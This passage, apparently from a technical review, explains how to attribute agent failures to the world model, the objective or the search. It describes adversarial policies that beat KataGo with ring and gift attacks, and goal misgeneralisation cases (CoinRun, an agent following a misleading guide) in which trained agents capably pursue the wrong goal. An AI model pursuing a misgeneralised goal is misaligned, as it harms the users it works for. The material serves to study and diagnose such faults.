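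Two parts can share the blame equally whether fixing the failure takes both repairs or only one. In the tests by Sakib and colleagues, success required both repairs. If the original planner solved nothing, each repair gets credit for 34 of the 68 percentage points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which presents a method for language-model agents, describes a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Each step again gets half the blame, but correcting either one prevents the failure.

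The interactions separate these cases. On the delivery robot, repairing the world model and the search gains 4, which is 8 less than the sum of their separate gains. Repairing the objective and the search gains 0, which is 4 less than the sum. The world model and the objective do not interact as a pair. Adding these pairwise effects to the single gains predicts the result of repairing everything:

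$$8+0+4-8-4+0=0 .$$

The real gain is 11, so the whole improvement depends on a three-way interaction.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* also tests all eight combinations of three repairs and summarises the interactions as a share of the joint gain. Its measure of this share is the joint gain minus the sum of the single gains, divided by the joint gain. The share is 5% for the captioning program and −9% for the robot. The robot's figure is close to zero only because large positive and negative interactions cancel, so a small share does not show that the faults are independent.

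### Dividing blame over time

Blame can also be divided among the steps of a run. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that performs well in its world model but worse in the real environment. The method replays the recorded run, using the world model's version of events at some steps and the real version at the others, and measures how much of the lost score is recovered. It then assigns each step a Shapley share of the loss.

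A run of 1,750 steps has $2^{1750}$ possible combinations, far too many to try. The method narrows them down by repeated halving:

1. Split the run into two blocks and compute each block's share as if it were a single step.
2. Discard any block whose share is close to zero.
3. Halve the remaining blocks and repeat until each contains one step.

For 1,750 steps this takes at most 11 rounds.

The agent scored the maximum of 21 in the ordinary version of the video game Pong, which served as its world model. It scored 15 in the "real" game, a copy in which the screen sometimes went black. Only two of the fifteen blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311, caused the lower score. (An appendix counts ten blackouts, with the same two responsible.) The blackout at step 536 did not affect the score until step 600. Comparing the two versions frame by frame would have flagged every blackout equally.

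Removing the two blackouts restored the full score, which is good evidence that they mattered. But Li and colleagues chose that pair using their method's own ranking, and they had no independent list of responsible blackouts to check the ranking against. They did know the right answer in a small grid world, where they planted one, two or five penalties in runs of up to a million steps, and the method found them all. That task was easier because each penalty lowered the score without affecting later events.

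Halving saves a great deal of computing. With a limit of 3,000 steps in Pong, the method needed 156 replays, while computing shares for all the steps at once failed even with 5,000. The saving rests on three assumptions:

- Few steps matter. The number of replays can double with each additional responsible step.
- A block's share is close to the sum of its steps' shares, so interactions within a block are small.
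- The errors that matter all push the score in the same direction.

Suppose a delivery takes eight steps, and an error at step 3 adds 6 minutes. Correcting steps 1 to 4 recovers the 6 minutes, and two more rounds of halving lead to step 3. But if an error at step 4 saves 6 minutes, correcting steps 1 to 4 together leaves the delivery time unchanged, and the method discards both errors in the first round. Li and colleagues suggest a second pass that uses the size of each change and ignores its direction. That would not help here, because the two errors cancel before anyone measures the change.

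The method also requires an environment that can return to an exact earlier state and continue from there, which a real street or kitchen cannot do. All the experiments compared two versions of a simulator, and none used a learned world model. Because the agent's policy stays fixed, the shares show when the world model's errors mattered but do not separate those errors from errors in search. For an agent that replans, an investigator could use halving to find the decisive planning round and then apply the three comparisons to that round.

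*Causal Agent Replay* points out that rerunning an agent from one changed step also draws new random outcomes for every later step, so a better result may just be luck. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by reusing the recorded outcomes for as long as the replay follows the original path.

### One cause, shares or an interaction

*CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a method for financial agents, cites an argument that a failure in a multi-agent system often has several plausible attributions, and that treating one as uniquely correct is an artifact of how benchmarks are built. It uses Shapley values only to divide the effect of infrastructure faults among individual messages. For planning agents, the pattern of gains can guide what to report:

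| Pattern | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| One repair recovers nearly the whole loss, and the others recover little | One cause |
| The repairs help in every combination, and their gains roughly add up | Shares, with the repairs and the outcome measure |
| A repair does harm in some combinations, or works only with another | The interaction, with the full grid |

In Singh's study, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, blaming the objective alone is justified because replacing only the objective fixed nearly all the failures on distant goals. The agent still succeeded 92% of the time with less than a third of the search budget, so the search was not a serious limit.

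The captioning results fit the middle row on average, though the harm to individual images is worth reporting too. The results cover only five of the eight combinations, so exact Shapley shares would require the other three. The delivery robot belongs in the last row, because listing its eight costs takes less space than explaining the shares and gives the engineers more information.

### How many failures are needed

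One failure can show that a fault exists, but it gives almost no information about how common the fault is. An engineer who examines only the first few failures can easily miss a less common fault. If a fault causes 10% of failures, the engineer needs to examine 29 independent failures to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it causes 5%, the engineer needs to examine 59.

Rates remain uncertain even after dozens of diagnoses, as the counts reported by Jia and colleagues show. The ranges below are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard measure of uncertainty in a proportion.

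| Planner | Search errors / failures | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM on Push-T | 29 / 34 | 85% | 70–94% |
| JEPA-WM on Push-T | 23 / 28 | 82% | 64–92% |
| DINO-WM on Wall | 19 / 25 | 76% | 57–89% |
| DINO-WM on Metaworld | 0 / 67 | 0% | 0–5% |
| V-JEPA-2-AC on RoboCasa | 0 / 10 | 0% | 0–28% |

These numbers are enough to conclude that search errors dominate on Push-T and are rare on Metaworld, but not to tell whether they are more common on Push-T than on Wall. Reliably detecting a difference between 85% and 76% would take about 300 failures of each planner. For a single rate, about 100 failures give a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points, and about 400 give 5.

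These calculations assume the failures are independent. The 96 Push-T episodes come from only 21 recorded trajectories, and failures from the same recording may share a cause. Jia and colleagues therefore treat whole trajectories as the units in their statistical tests. If all failures from the same trajectory had the same label, the 34 failures would count as at most 21 independent ones, and the interval for DINO-WM would widen to roughly 65–95%.

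The share of failures attributed to a part also differs from the gain to expect from repairing that part. On Push-T, where most of DINO-WM's failures were search errors, a search four times larger solved only eight more episodes.

Estimating an interaction takes far more data than estimating a share. Suppose an engineer runs 100 independent episodes with each of the eight versions of an agent, and success rates are near 50%. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points for a Shapley share and about 28 for the three-way interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the share would take about 14 times as many episodes. Running all eight versions from the same starting states with the same random seeds usually reduces the number of episodes needed, because differences in difficulty between episodes then largely cancel.

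## When the parts cannot be taken out and tested

The tests described so far require an agent whose predictions and objective can be read and replaced separately. Some agents compute a single number that combines the two. With others, an investigator can see only what the agent does.

### Value functions combine a forecast with a valuation

A learned value function estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a given state onwards. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the value of state $s$ is

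$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big].$$

The value of an action depends on how likely each outcome is and how much it is worth, but the network outputs only the total. Suppose a delivery robot has an 80% chance of completing a delivery worth 10, so the correct value is 8, but its network outputs 5. The error could come from putting the chance at 50%, or from having the chance right but treating the delivery as worth 6.25, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

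Planners save computation by looking only a few steps ahead and using a value function to estimate the rest. The value function then fills part of the world model's role, because it forecasts what happens after the look-ahead ends, and part of the objective's, because it scores the state where the look-ahead stops.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go makes a good test case because its rules and goal are exact. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, can always compute which position a move leads to and who has won a finished game. Its learned part is a neural network with two main outputs, a policy head that suggests moves and a value head that estimates the chance of winning. A tree search explores possible continuations, using the policy head to choose among them and the value head to evaluate the positions they reach. Researchers measure the amount of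 search in visits per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary is otherwise weak at Go and loses to human amateurs.

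For most of a lost game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a post about the attack. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called liberties, so the network has to count them. Wu thinks the network passes counts from stone to stone and adds them up. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can keep going round, so that the network counts the same liberties several times.

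Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation and had some evidence from editing the positions. When an edit broke the ring but left the group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement went away. This is strong evidence that the ring triggers the error, though it does not confirm how the network counts.

The three comparisons can label this failure as an objective error or a world-model error, depending on what "outcome" means. Suppose KataGo searches ten moves ahead and its opponent plays as predicted. The losing move leads to a position that the value head rates at 99%, and a move that would have saved the game leads to one rated at 98%. KataGo chose the higher-rated move, so this is not a search error. If "outcome" means the position after ten moves, KataGo predicted it correctly but scored it wrongly, which is an objective error. If it means the finished game, scoring by win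 or loss ranks the two moves correctly, but KataGo predicted the result wrongly, which is a world-model error.

The world-model label is more informative here because nothing is wrong with the goal of winning. Under either label, the repair is to train the network to judge rings.

### Does deeper search cure the fault?

Unlimited search would. A program that followed every line of play to the end of the game would not need a value head. Affordable search helps, but often not enough:

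| Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate | With more search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |

The figures for December 2023 come from a newly trained adversary described in FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board*. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

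The improvement is probably slow partly because the search relies on the same network. If both the policy and value heads misjudge rings, many of the extra visits go to moves that only look safe, and the value head then misjudges the resulting positions.

In another attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more. In comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu called it a blind spot of only two or three moves, which is why search fixes it more easily. Wu also found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change with the version of the repetition rule, so the network ignored a rule that the search applies exactly.

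### Defences against the Go attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game, but after further training against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

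| Defence | Win rate of a new ring attack |
| --- | --- |
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The transformer was a test of Wu's explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between nearby points. A transformer can relate distant points directly, yet it had the same weakness, so convolution is not necessary for the weakness to arise. The rarity of large rings in self-play remains a plausible cause. Wu estimates that rings of the dangerous kind occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, which gives a network few examples to learn from.

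Nine rounds of training made attacks harder. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that began from ring positions, the original adversary beat this network 24% of the time, whereas it beat a purely convolutional network 70% of the time. However, Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network. The transformer built by Tseng and colleagues lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but a retrained adversary beat it 78% of the time. A good result against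 an old attack is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone.

The weakness apparently persists. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026), a Chinese news report, the former champion Ke Jie says people can beat the top programs with deliberately bizarre play, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. The report has no game records, but Wang and colleagues documented the same feat years earlier, when a Go expert on their team learned the ring attack and won with it by hand.

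The programs remain very strong in ordinary play. A month before Ke's remarks, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, but said afterwards that he could not be confident of doing so consistently (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

### Models trained only to predict reward, value and policy

MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari video games, plans with a world model that it has to learn. The model turns the current observation into a hidden state and predicts how that state changes with each action. Over $K$ predicted steps, the training loss is essentially

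$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell(\hat r_k,r_{t+k})+\ell(\hat v_k,v^{\text{targ}}_{t+k})+\ell(\hat p_k,p^{\text{targ}}_{t+k})\Big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between a prediction and its target. The targets are the reward received, an estimate of value and the move probabilities that the search produced. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the predicted transition has no target of its own, so nothing requires the hidden state to resemble the real one.

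*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets this kind of training through an idea called value equivalence. Two models $\hat P$ and $P$ are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if, for every state $s$, policy $\pi$ and function $V$ in those sets,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim\hat P(s,a)}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim P(s,a)}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

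World models that make the same predictions about an objective can differ in everything else. Suppose a delivery robot learns a model that only has to predict what its objective measures, and the objective counts only minutes. If a route across the lawn and a paved path both take 6 minutes, the model may treat them as the same. That does no harm until the engineers add a penalty for crossing the lawn. The new objective is correct, but the model does not distinguish the routes that the robot now has to rank. An engineer who swaps in a better objective and sees no improvement could wrongly conclude that the old objective was fine.

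A model of this kind can also be wrong about unfamiliar plans. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model generalises poorly when it evaluates policies it has not seen, which limits how much planning can improve on the agent's existing policy. The policy head reduces the problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. Success with the usual search is therefore weak evidence that the model would score a human demonstration correctly. Weakening the policy head's influence to widen the search may also send the search where the model is least reliable.

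An investigator cannot check MuZero's hidden states against real ones, but can still compare the rewards and values it predicted for a plan with the rewards that followed.

### One action, several explanations

Suppose an investigator sees a delivery robot cross the lawn and knows nothing about its internal parts. The route times and the staff's penalty for the lawn are the same as before. At least three different robots would behave this way:

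| Fault | World model | Objective | Costs the robot compares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Correct | Minutes only | Lawn 6, back door 9 |
| World model | Lawn marked as pavement | Minutes, plus 10 for lawn | Lawn 6, back door 9 |
| Search | Correct | Minutes, plus 10 for lawn | Lawn 16, ramp 20 |

Even the predicted costs are identical for the two robots, though one has only its objective wrong and the other has only its map of the lawn wrong.

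Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, $p(R)=\pi$. The planner includes everything that affects how the agent turns its goal into behaviour, such as false beliefs, limited search and biases. Even an observer who knows the environment and the whole policy cannot work out the reward function, because any reward function produces $\pi$ when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.

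An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Any pair that fits the behaviour yields $\pi$ in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward. So the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy:

$$K(p,R)\ge K(\pi)-c,$$

where $c$ is a constant for the length of that step. But some absurd pairs nearly reach this minimum, because a short program can build them from $\pi$:

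- The planner always outputs $\pi$, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

A realistic account of a person's goals and biases contains more information than the policy alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex than these pairs. It also has an opposite of about the same complexity. Define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

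$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi,$$

so an agent that wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible behaves in exactly the same way.

The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state these results only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

These absurd explanations predict the agent's behaviour perfectly, so they are harmless when the aim is only to forecast it, but they matter when the aim is to repair it. Suppose engineers attribute a robot's late deliveries to bad planning and install a better planner. Deliveries will improve if the robot's reward is $R$, but will get as bad as possible if it is $-R$.

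### Ways to narrow the explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's goals all the time, but argue that this requires assumptions that people cannot get from behaviour alone. A common assumption is that agents usually choose the better action and make mistakes at random. It fails when the mistakes are systematic. For example, a robot that takes a slow ramp every day because its map is wrong would appear to like the ramp. For a machine, engineers can often base their assumptions on the code, the training reward or the logs as well as behaviour.

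Observing the agent in more environments helps only if the explanations predict different behaviour there. If the lawn route takes 10 minutes instead of 6, the robot with the wrong objective and the robot with the wrong map both use the back door. At another site where both have a correct map, the robot with the wrong objective still crosses the lawn, while the robot that had the wrong map avoids it. This test works because the map error is confined to one site. A robot whose camera can't recognise grass would behave just like a robot whose objective ignores grass at every site the investigator tries.

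A new goal can distinguish even these two robots. If the engineers tell both to park on the nearest patch of grass, only the robot that recognises grass can do it reliably. The test works only if both robots adopt the new goal.

When engineers can access one part, a swap test is more direct. The robot with the wrong map, for example, would go to the back door if the map's label for the lawn were corrected. Wu used a similar method with edited Go positions, but changed the input rather than the network.

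### Recovering a world model from a policy

If an agent can pursue many known goals, its choices can reveal its world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, compare this with two more familiar problems:

| Problem | What is known | What it yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy and world model | Goal |
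| World-model recovery | Policy and goal | World model |

One method gives the agent either-or goals and observes which option it pursues. For example, suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. With its first action, the agent bets that the door will open either at most $k$ times in ten attempts or more than $k$ times. A competent agent bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 or less and on "at most $k$" when $k$ is 7 or more. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that the door opens.

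The theorem needs an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with fixed transition probabilities. The agent must observe the full state and act without randomness. It must also achieve goals made of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, with $n>1$, at a rate of at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the recovered one, then

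$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.075. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error is at most 0.015, which is larger than the probability. Relative to the probability, the guarantee is weakest for rare events, which can decide whether a plan works. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

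The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at the goals it is given, which a failing agent may not be. In experiments, the method still recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the required competence. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it does not cover failures caused by a wrong estimate of the current state.

### Recovering a world model from Q-values

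A Q-value is the total future reward an agent expects after taking a given action in a given state. The Q-values for a single goal may not be enough to determine the agent's world model. For instance, in a maze where the only reward is for reaching the exit, they show whether a step brings the agent closer to the exit but not which of two equally distant squares it leads to.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, solve this problem by using several goals. For each goal $g$, the agent's Q-values should satisfy

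$$Q(s,a,g)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s',g)+\gamma V(s',g)\big].$$

If the rewards, policy and Q-values are known, only the probabilities $P$ are unknown, and every goal adds an equation. A method called P-learning adjusts a candidate world model until these equations hold as closely as possible.

Suppose a robot presses a lift button and may end up on floor 1, 2 or 3. The floors are worth 10, 6 and 2 for one goal, and 0, 8 and 0 for another. These numbers are the values of the square bracket above. The robot's Q-values for pressing the button are 6 and 4. If the lift is known to be deterministic, the 6 alone shows that it goes to floor 2 (and the 4 would contradict this). If its destination is random, the equations are

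$$10p_1+6p_2+2p_3=6,\qquad 8p_2=4,\qquad p_1+p_2+p_3=1,$$

and the only solution is 25%, 50% and 25%.

Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals are enough when the Q-values are exact:

| Environment | Goals that are enough |
| --- | --- |
| Finite and deterministic | One, for almost any reward function |
| Finite and random | As many as there are states, for almost any reward functions |
| Continuous and deterministic | Sometimes a finite number |
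| Continuous and random | A continuous range of goals |

In practice, a few goals were often enough to recover the agent's world model. In FourRooms, a small grid world, nearly perfect recovery took one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind disturbed them and 20 when the agent could be teleported. Four goals were enough for Reacher, a jointed-arm task, despite its continuous states. The agent had trained only to reach positions, but the recovered model was accurate enough to plan for target velocities too. Agents that performed better yielded more accurate models (rank correlation 0.98).

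The recovered model can serve as the missing world model in the three comparisons, but only if the assumed rewards are the ones the agent has really learned. Suppose the lift robot has the right probabilities but has wrongly learned to expect 8 extra points on floor 3 for the first goal. It then values that floor at 10 instead of 2, and its Q-value rises from 6 to 8. An investigator who uses the correct rewards would solve

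$$10p_1+6p_2+2p_3=8,\qquad 8p_2=4,\qquad p_1+p_2+p_3=1,$$

and get 50%, 50% and 0%. The recovered world model would contain a false belief that the lift never goes to floor 3, when the real fault is in what the robot values.

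## What a claim of goal misgeneralisation has to show

An agent that learned from a correct reward can still fail when its surroundings change. Engineers usually conclude that it lacks a skill if it moves clumsily, but if it moves smoothly to the wrong place, they may conclude that it learned the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Behaviour alone can't establish this claim about the agent's objective, because a wrong world model or a limited search can lead an agent to the same wrong place.

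### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. To make this precise, they compare two kinds of explanation for the path $\tau$ that it takes. An "agent" explanation assumes that the path serves some reward function $R$. A "device" explanation assumes that it follows from a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to observations. Each kind assigns the path a probability, averaged over all the candidates with prior weights $\eta$:

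$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$. Langosco and colleagues applied this test to four kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid. The middle columns are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

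| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly separates the agent that heads for the wrong place from the one that is lost. But this case was easy, because a script generated the paths and shortest routes are easy to distinguish from random moves. The devices could respond only to the type of square in front of them. A lookup table that stored one move for every square would produce the same direct paths and count as an agent. The test therefore detects behaviour that looks goal-directed, whatever produces it. Langosco and colleagues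 acknowledge that sensible priors over objectives are hard to choose and that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. They rely on other experiments for their video-game agents.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If it is not, they call the failure one of capability. They count a system as capable of a task if quick tuning, such as training on a small amount of extra data, would make it perform well. Their definition covers any learning system. It requires the system's behaviour to accomplish a task other than the intended one, but does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

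One of their examples involves something close to a planning agent. An assistant learns from Alice's past bookings how much weight she gives to cost, stops and night flights, then books the flight with the highest score. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3. In both training examples she picked the only non-stop flight, so weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit her choices just as well, and the assistant happens to learn those. It must then choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight costing 4 and a night flight costing 8. Alice would score them −4 and −11, but the assistant scores them 4 and 10 and books the night flight.

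In this example, anyone can verify that the assistant knows the facts about both flights, that it compares all the options, and that changing its weights would fix the choice. In a neural network, an investigator has to establish each of these points by experiment.

### Why a better world model can make things worse

The distinction matters because, as Ngo and colleagues argue, better predictions help an agent that fails through incompetence but make one with a biased reward model better at pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose an agent pursues an outcome that does its users 10 units of harm, but its poor predictions let it succeed only 30% of the time. The average harm is 3 units per attempt. A better world model that raises the success rate to 90% raises the average harm to 9 units. Measures that usually help an agent in new settings can therefore be useless or harmful when its goal is wrong.

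The argument assumes that the bias is in the reward model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies planners for which that can be false. These planners set themselves intermediate targets, some of which are impossible to reach. In one game, an agent that has picked up a sword can't get back to a state in which it has only a shield. If it wrongly predicts that it can, it may pursue that target, and an observer might think it had the wrong goal.

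Zhao improved several kinds of planning agent by training an additional network to estimate whether a target is reachable, so that the planner could reject impossible ones. Zhao argues that correcting false beliefs about which targets are reachable reduces both goal misgeneralisation and capability misgeneralisation. Better prediction fixes the failures in these agents, so an engineer who blamed the final goal would change the wrong component.

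### CoinRun: four explanations for one failure

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

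The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation. At least four different faults could produce the same behaviour:

- The agent's objective favours going right, not getting the coin.
- Its objective favours the coin, but its world model places the coin by the end wall.
- Its objective favours the coin, but its estimate of the present state leaves out a coin in an unfamiliar place.
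- It has no objective at all, only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles.

If the agent expects something false about the coin or fails to notice the coin, the error is in its world model. Langosco and colleagues mention that the agent might not recognise a coin that has moved.

Their network has two outputs: an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward help to train the actor. They compared the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference at any stage. If the critic had associated reward with seeing the coin, its estimate should have been lower at an end wall without one.

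This evidence has two weaknesses. The critic does not choose the agent's moves, and its value estimates mix a forecast with a valuation. A high estimate at the end could mean either that the place is worth reaching or that a coin is probably there.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 runs that got that far. The actor was therefore not aiming for the wall or the spot beside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. The agent usually ended up there, but only because a solid wall stopped it.

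Shah and colleagues tested the actor's response to the coin more directly. They trained their own CoinRun agent, with a memory, and then made the coin invisible. Its score hardly changed, which suggests that it collected coins only by bumping into them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a script that always moves right and jumps at random. Over 50,000 levels, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% and the script in 55.50%. That gap is too large to be chance over so many levels, but the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, so it survives to bump into more coins. In one level, the coin was visible behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the end wall.

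Langosco and colleagues also put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, which made agents much more likely to pursue it in the tests. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. So the network can learn to see and pursue coins, and the lack of variety in training was a cause of the failure. But moving the coins during training would correct a wrong objective, a wrong expectation, a blind spot or a habit, so the improvement does not show which of these the original agent had.

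| Explanation | Critic ignores the coin | Actor passes through the wall | Moving 2% of coins in training helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective favours going right | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| World model places the coin by the wall | Counts against | Counts against | Fits |
| State estimate leaves out a moved coin | Fits only if the network also ignores coins in the usual place | Fits if the agent keeps looking further right | Fits |
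| Habit of moving right | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The evidence makes a false expectation about the wall unlikely but does not rule out a blind spot or a habit. To check for a blind spot, an investigator could train a small detector on the network's internal activity, as Kwon and colleagues did with obstacles in a driving simulator. If the detector finds moved coins, the network registers them. To check for a habit, the investigator could build levels where the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end. An agent that moves right out of habit would get stuck, while one that plans a route to the end would take the detour.

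Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment is better evidence of a learned destination than the more famous one with the coin. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way to that corner in new mazes. The route to the corner often leads away from it for a while, so a simple habit of moving up and right would not be enough to get there.

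### The agent that followed a bad guide

Shah and colleagues describe a failure that other researchers found by accident. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for a correct sphere and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, a guide that knew the order was often present and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the guide and to remember the order once the guide had gone. It received no reward for following the guide in itself, although it was also trained to predict the guide's position.

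Shah and colleagues then replaced the guide with one that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing reward, even though it received its latest reward as an input. It did far worse than a randomly moving agent, which usually scores 0 or 1.

The agent clearly kept its ability to move around obstacles and follow a guide. In a different test, when Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it lost that ability and got stuck in one place.

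"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" describes an agent that kept following its partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order, despite penalties, and concludes that its goal was to follow the partner. The agent may instead have pursued reward but kept predicting that the partner's next sphere would be the right one, as it always had been in training. The agent received its reward as an input, so it could have noticed the mistake, but it may not have learned that a penalty is a sign that the partner is wrong. An investigator could distinguish the two explanations by checking the agent's own estimate of future reward. If the estimate stays high after several penalties, the agent has a false belief about its partner. If it drops and the agent still follows, although it could do better alone, a wrong goal becomes more likely.

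The agent might also be unable to discover the order by trial and error, which is a different skill from remembering it after the guide leaves. Running the agent with no guide from the start would show whether it can. If it can't, a short period of extra training would show whether it can learn to do so quickly, as the definition by Shah and colleagues requires. The agent's developers have proposed training with a wider range of guides. That may well repair the failure, but it would correct either a wrong goal or a false belief, so success would not show which one was at fault.

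### A checklist for the claim

A claim of goal misgeneralisation requires the training reward to be correct. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that misgeneralises its goal scores badly on its reward, unlike one that exploits a badly written reward. If the reward was correct, the claim should meet five conditions.

1. The agent keeps its competence in the new setting. In conference slides, Langosco and colleagues contrast the moved coin with a CoinRun agent that fails because the picture's contrast has changed, which is a failure of capability. Not everyone keeps to this distinction. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis on readable decision-tree policies, presents as goal misgeneralisation an agent that gets stuck when the goal or the lava in its small world moves. An agent that is merely stuck does not meet either definition.

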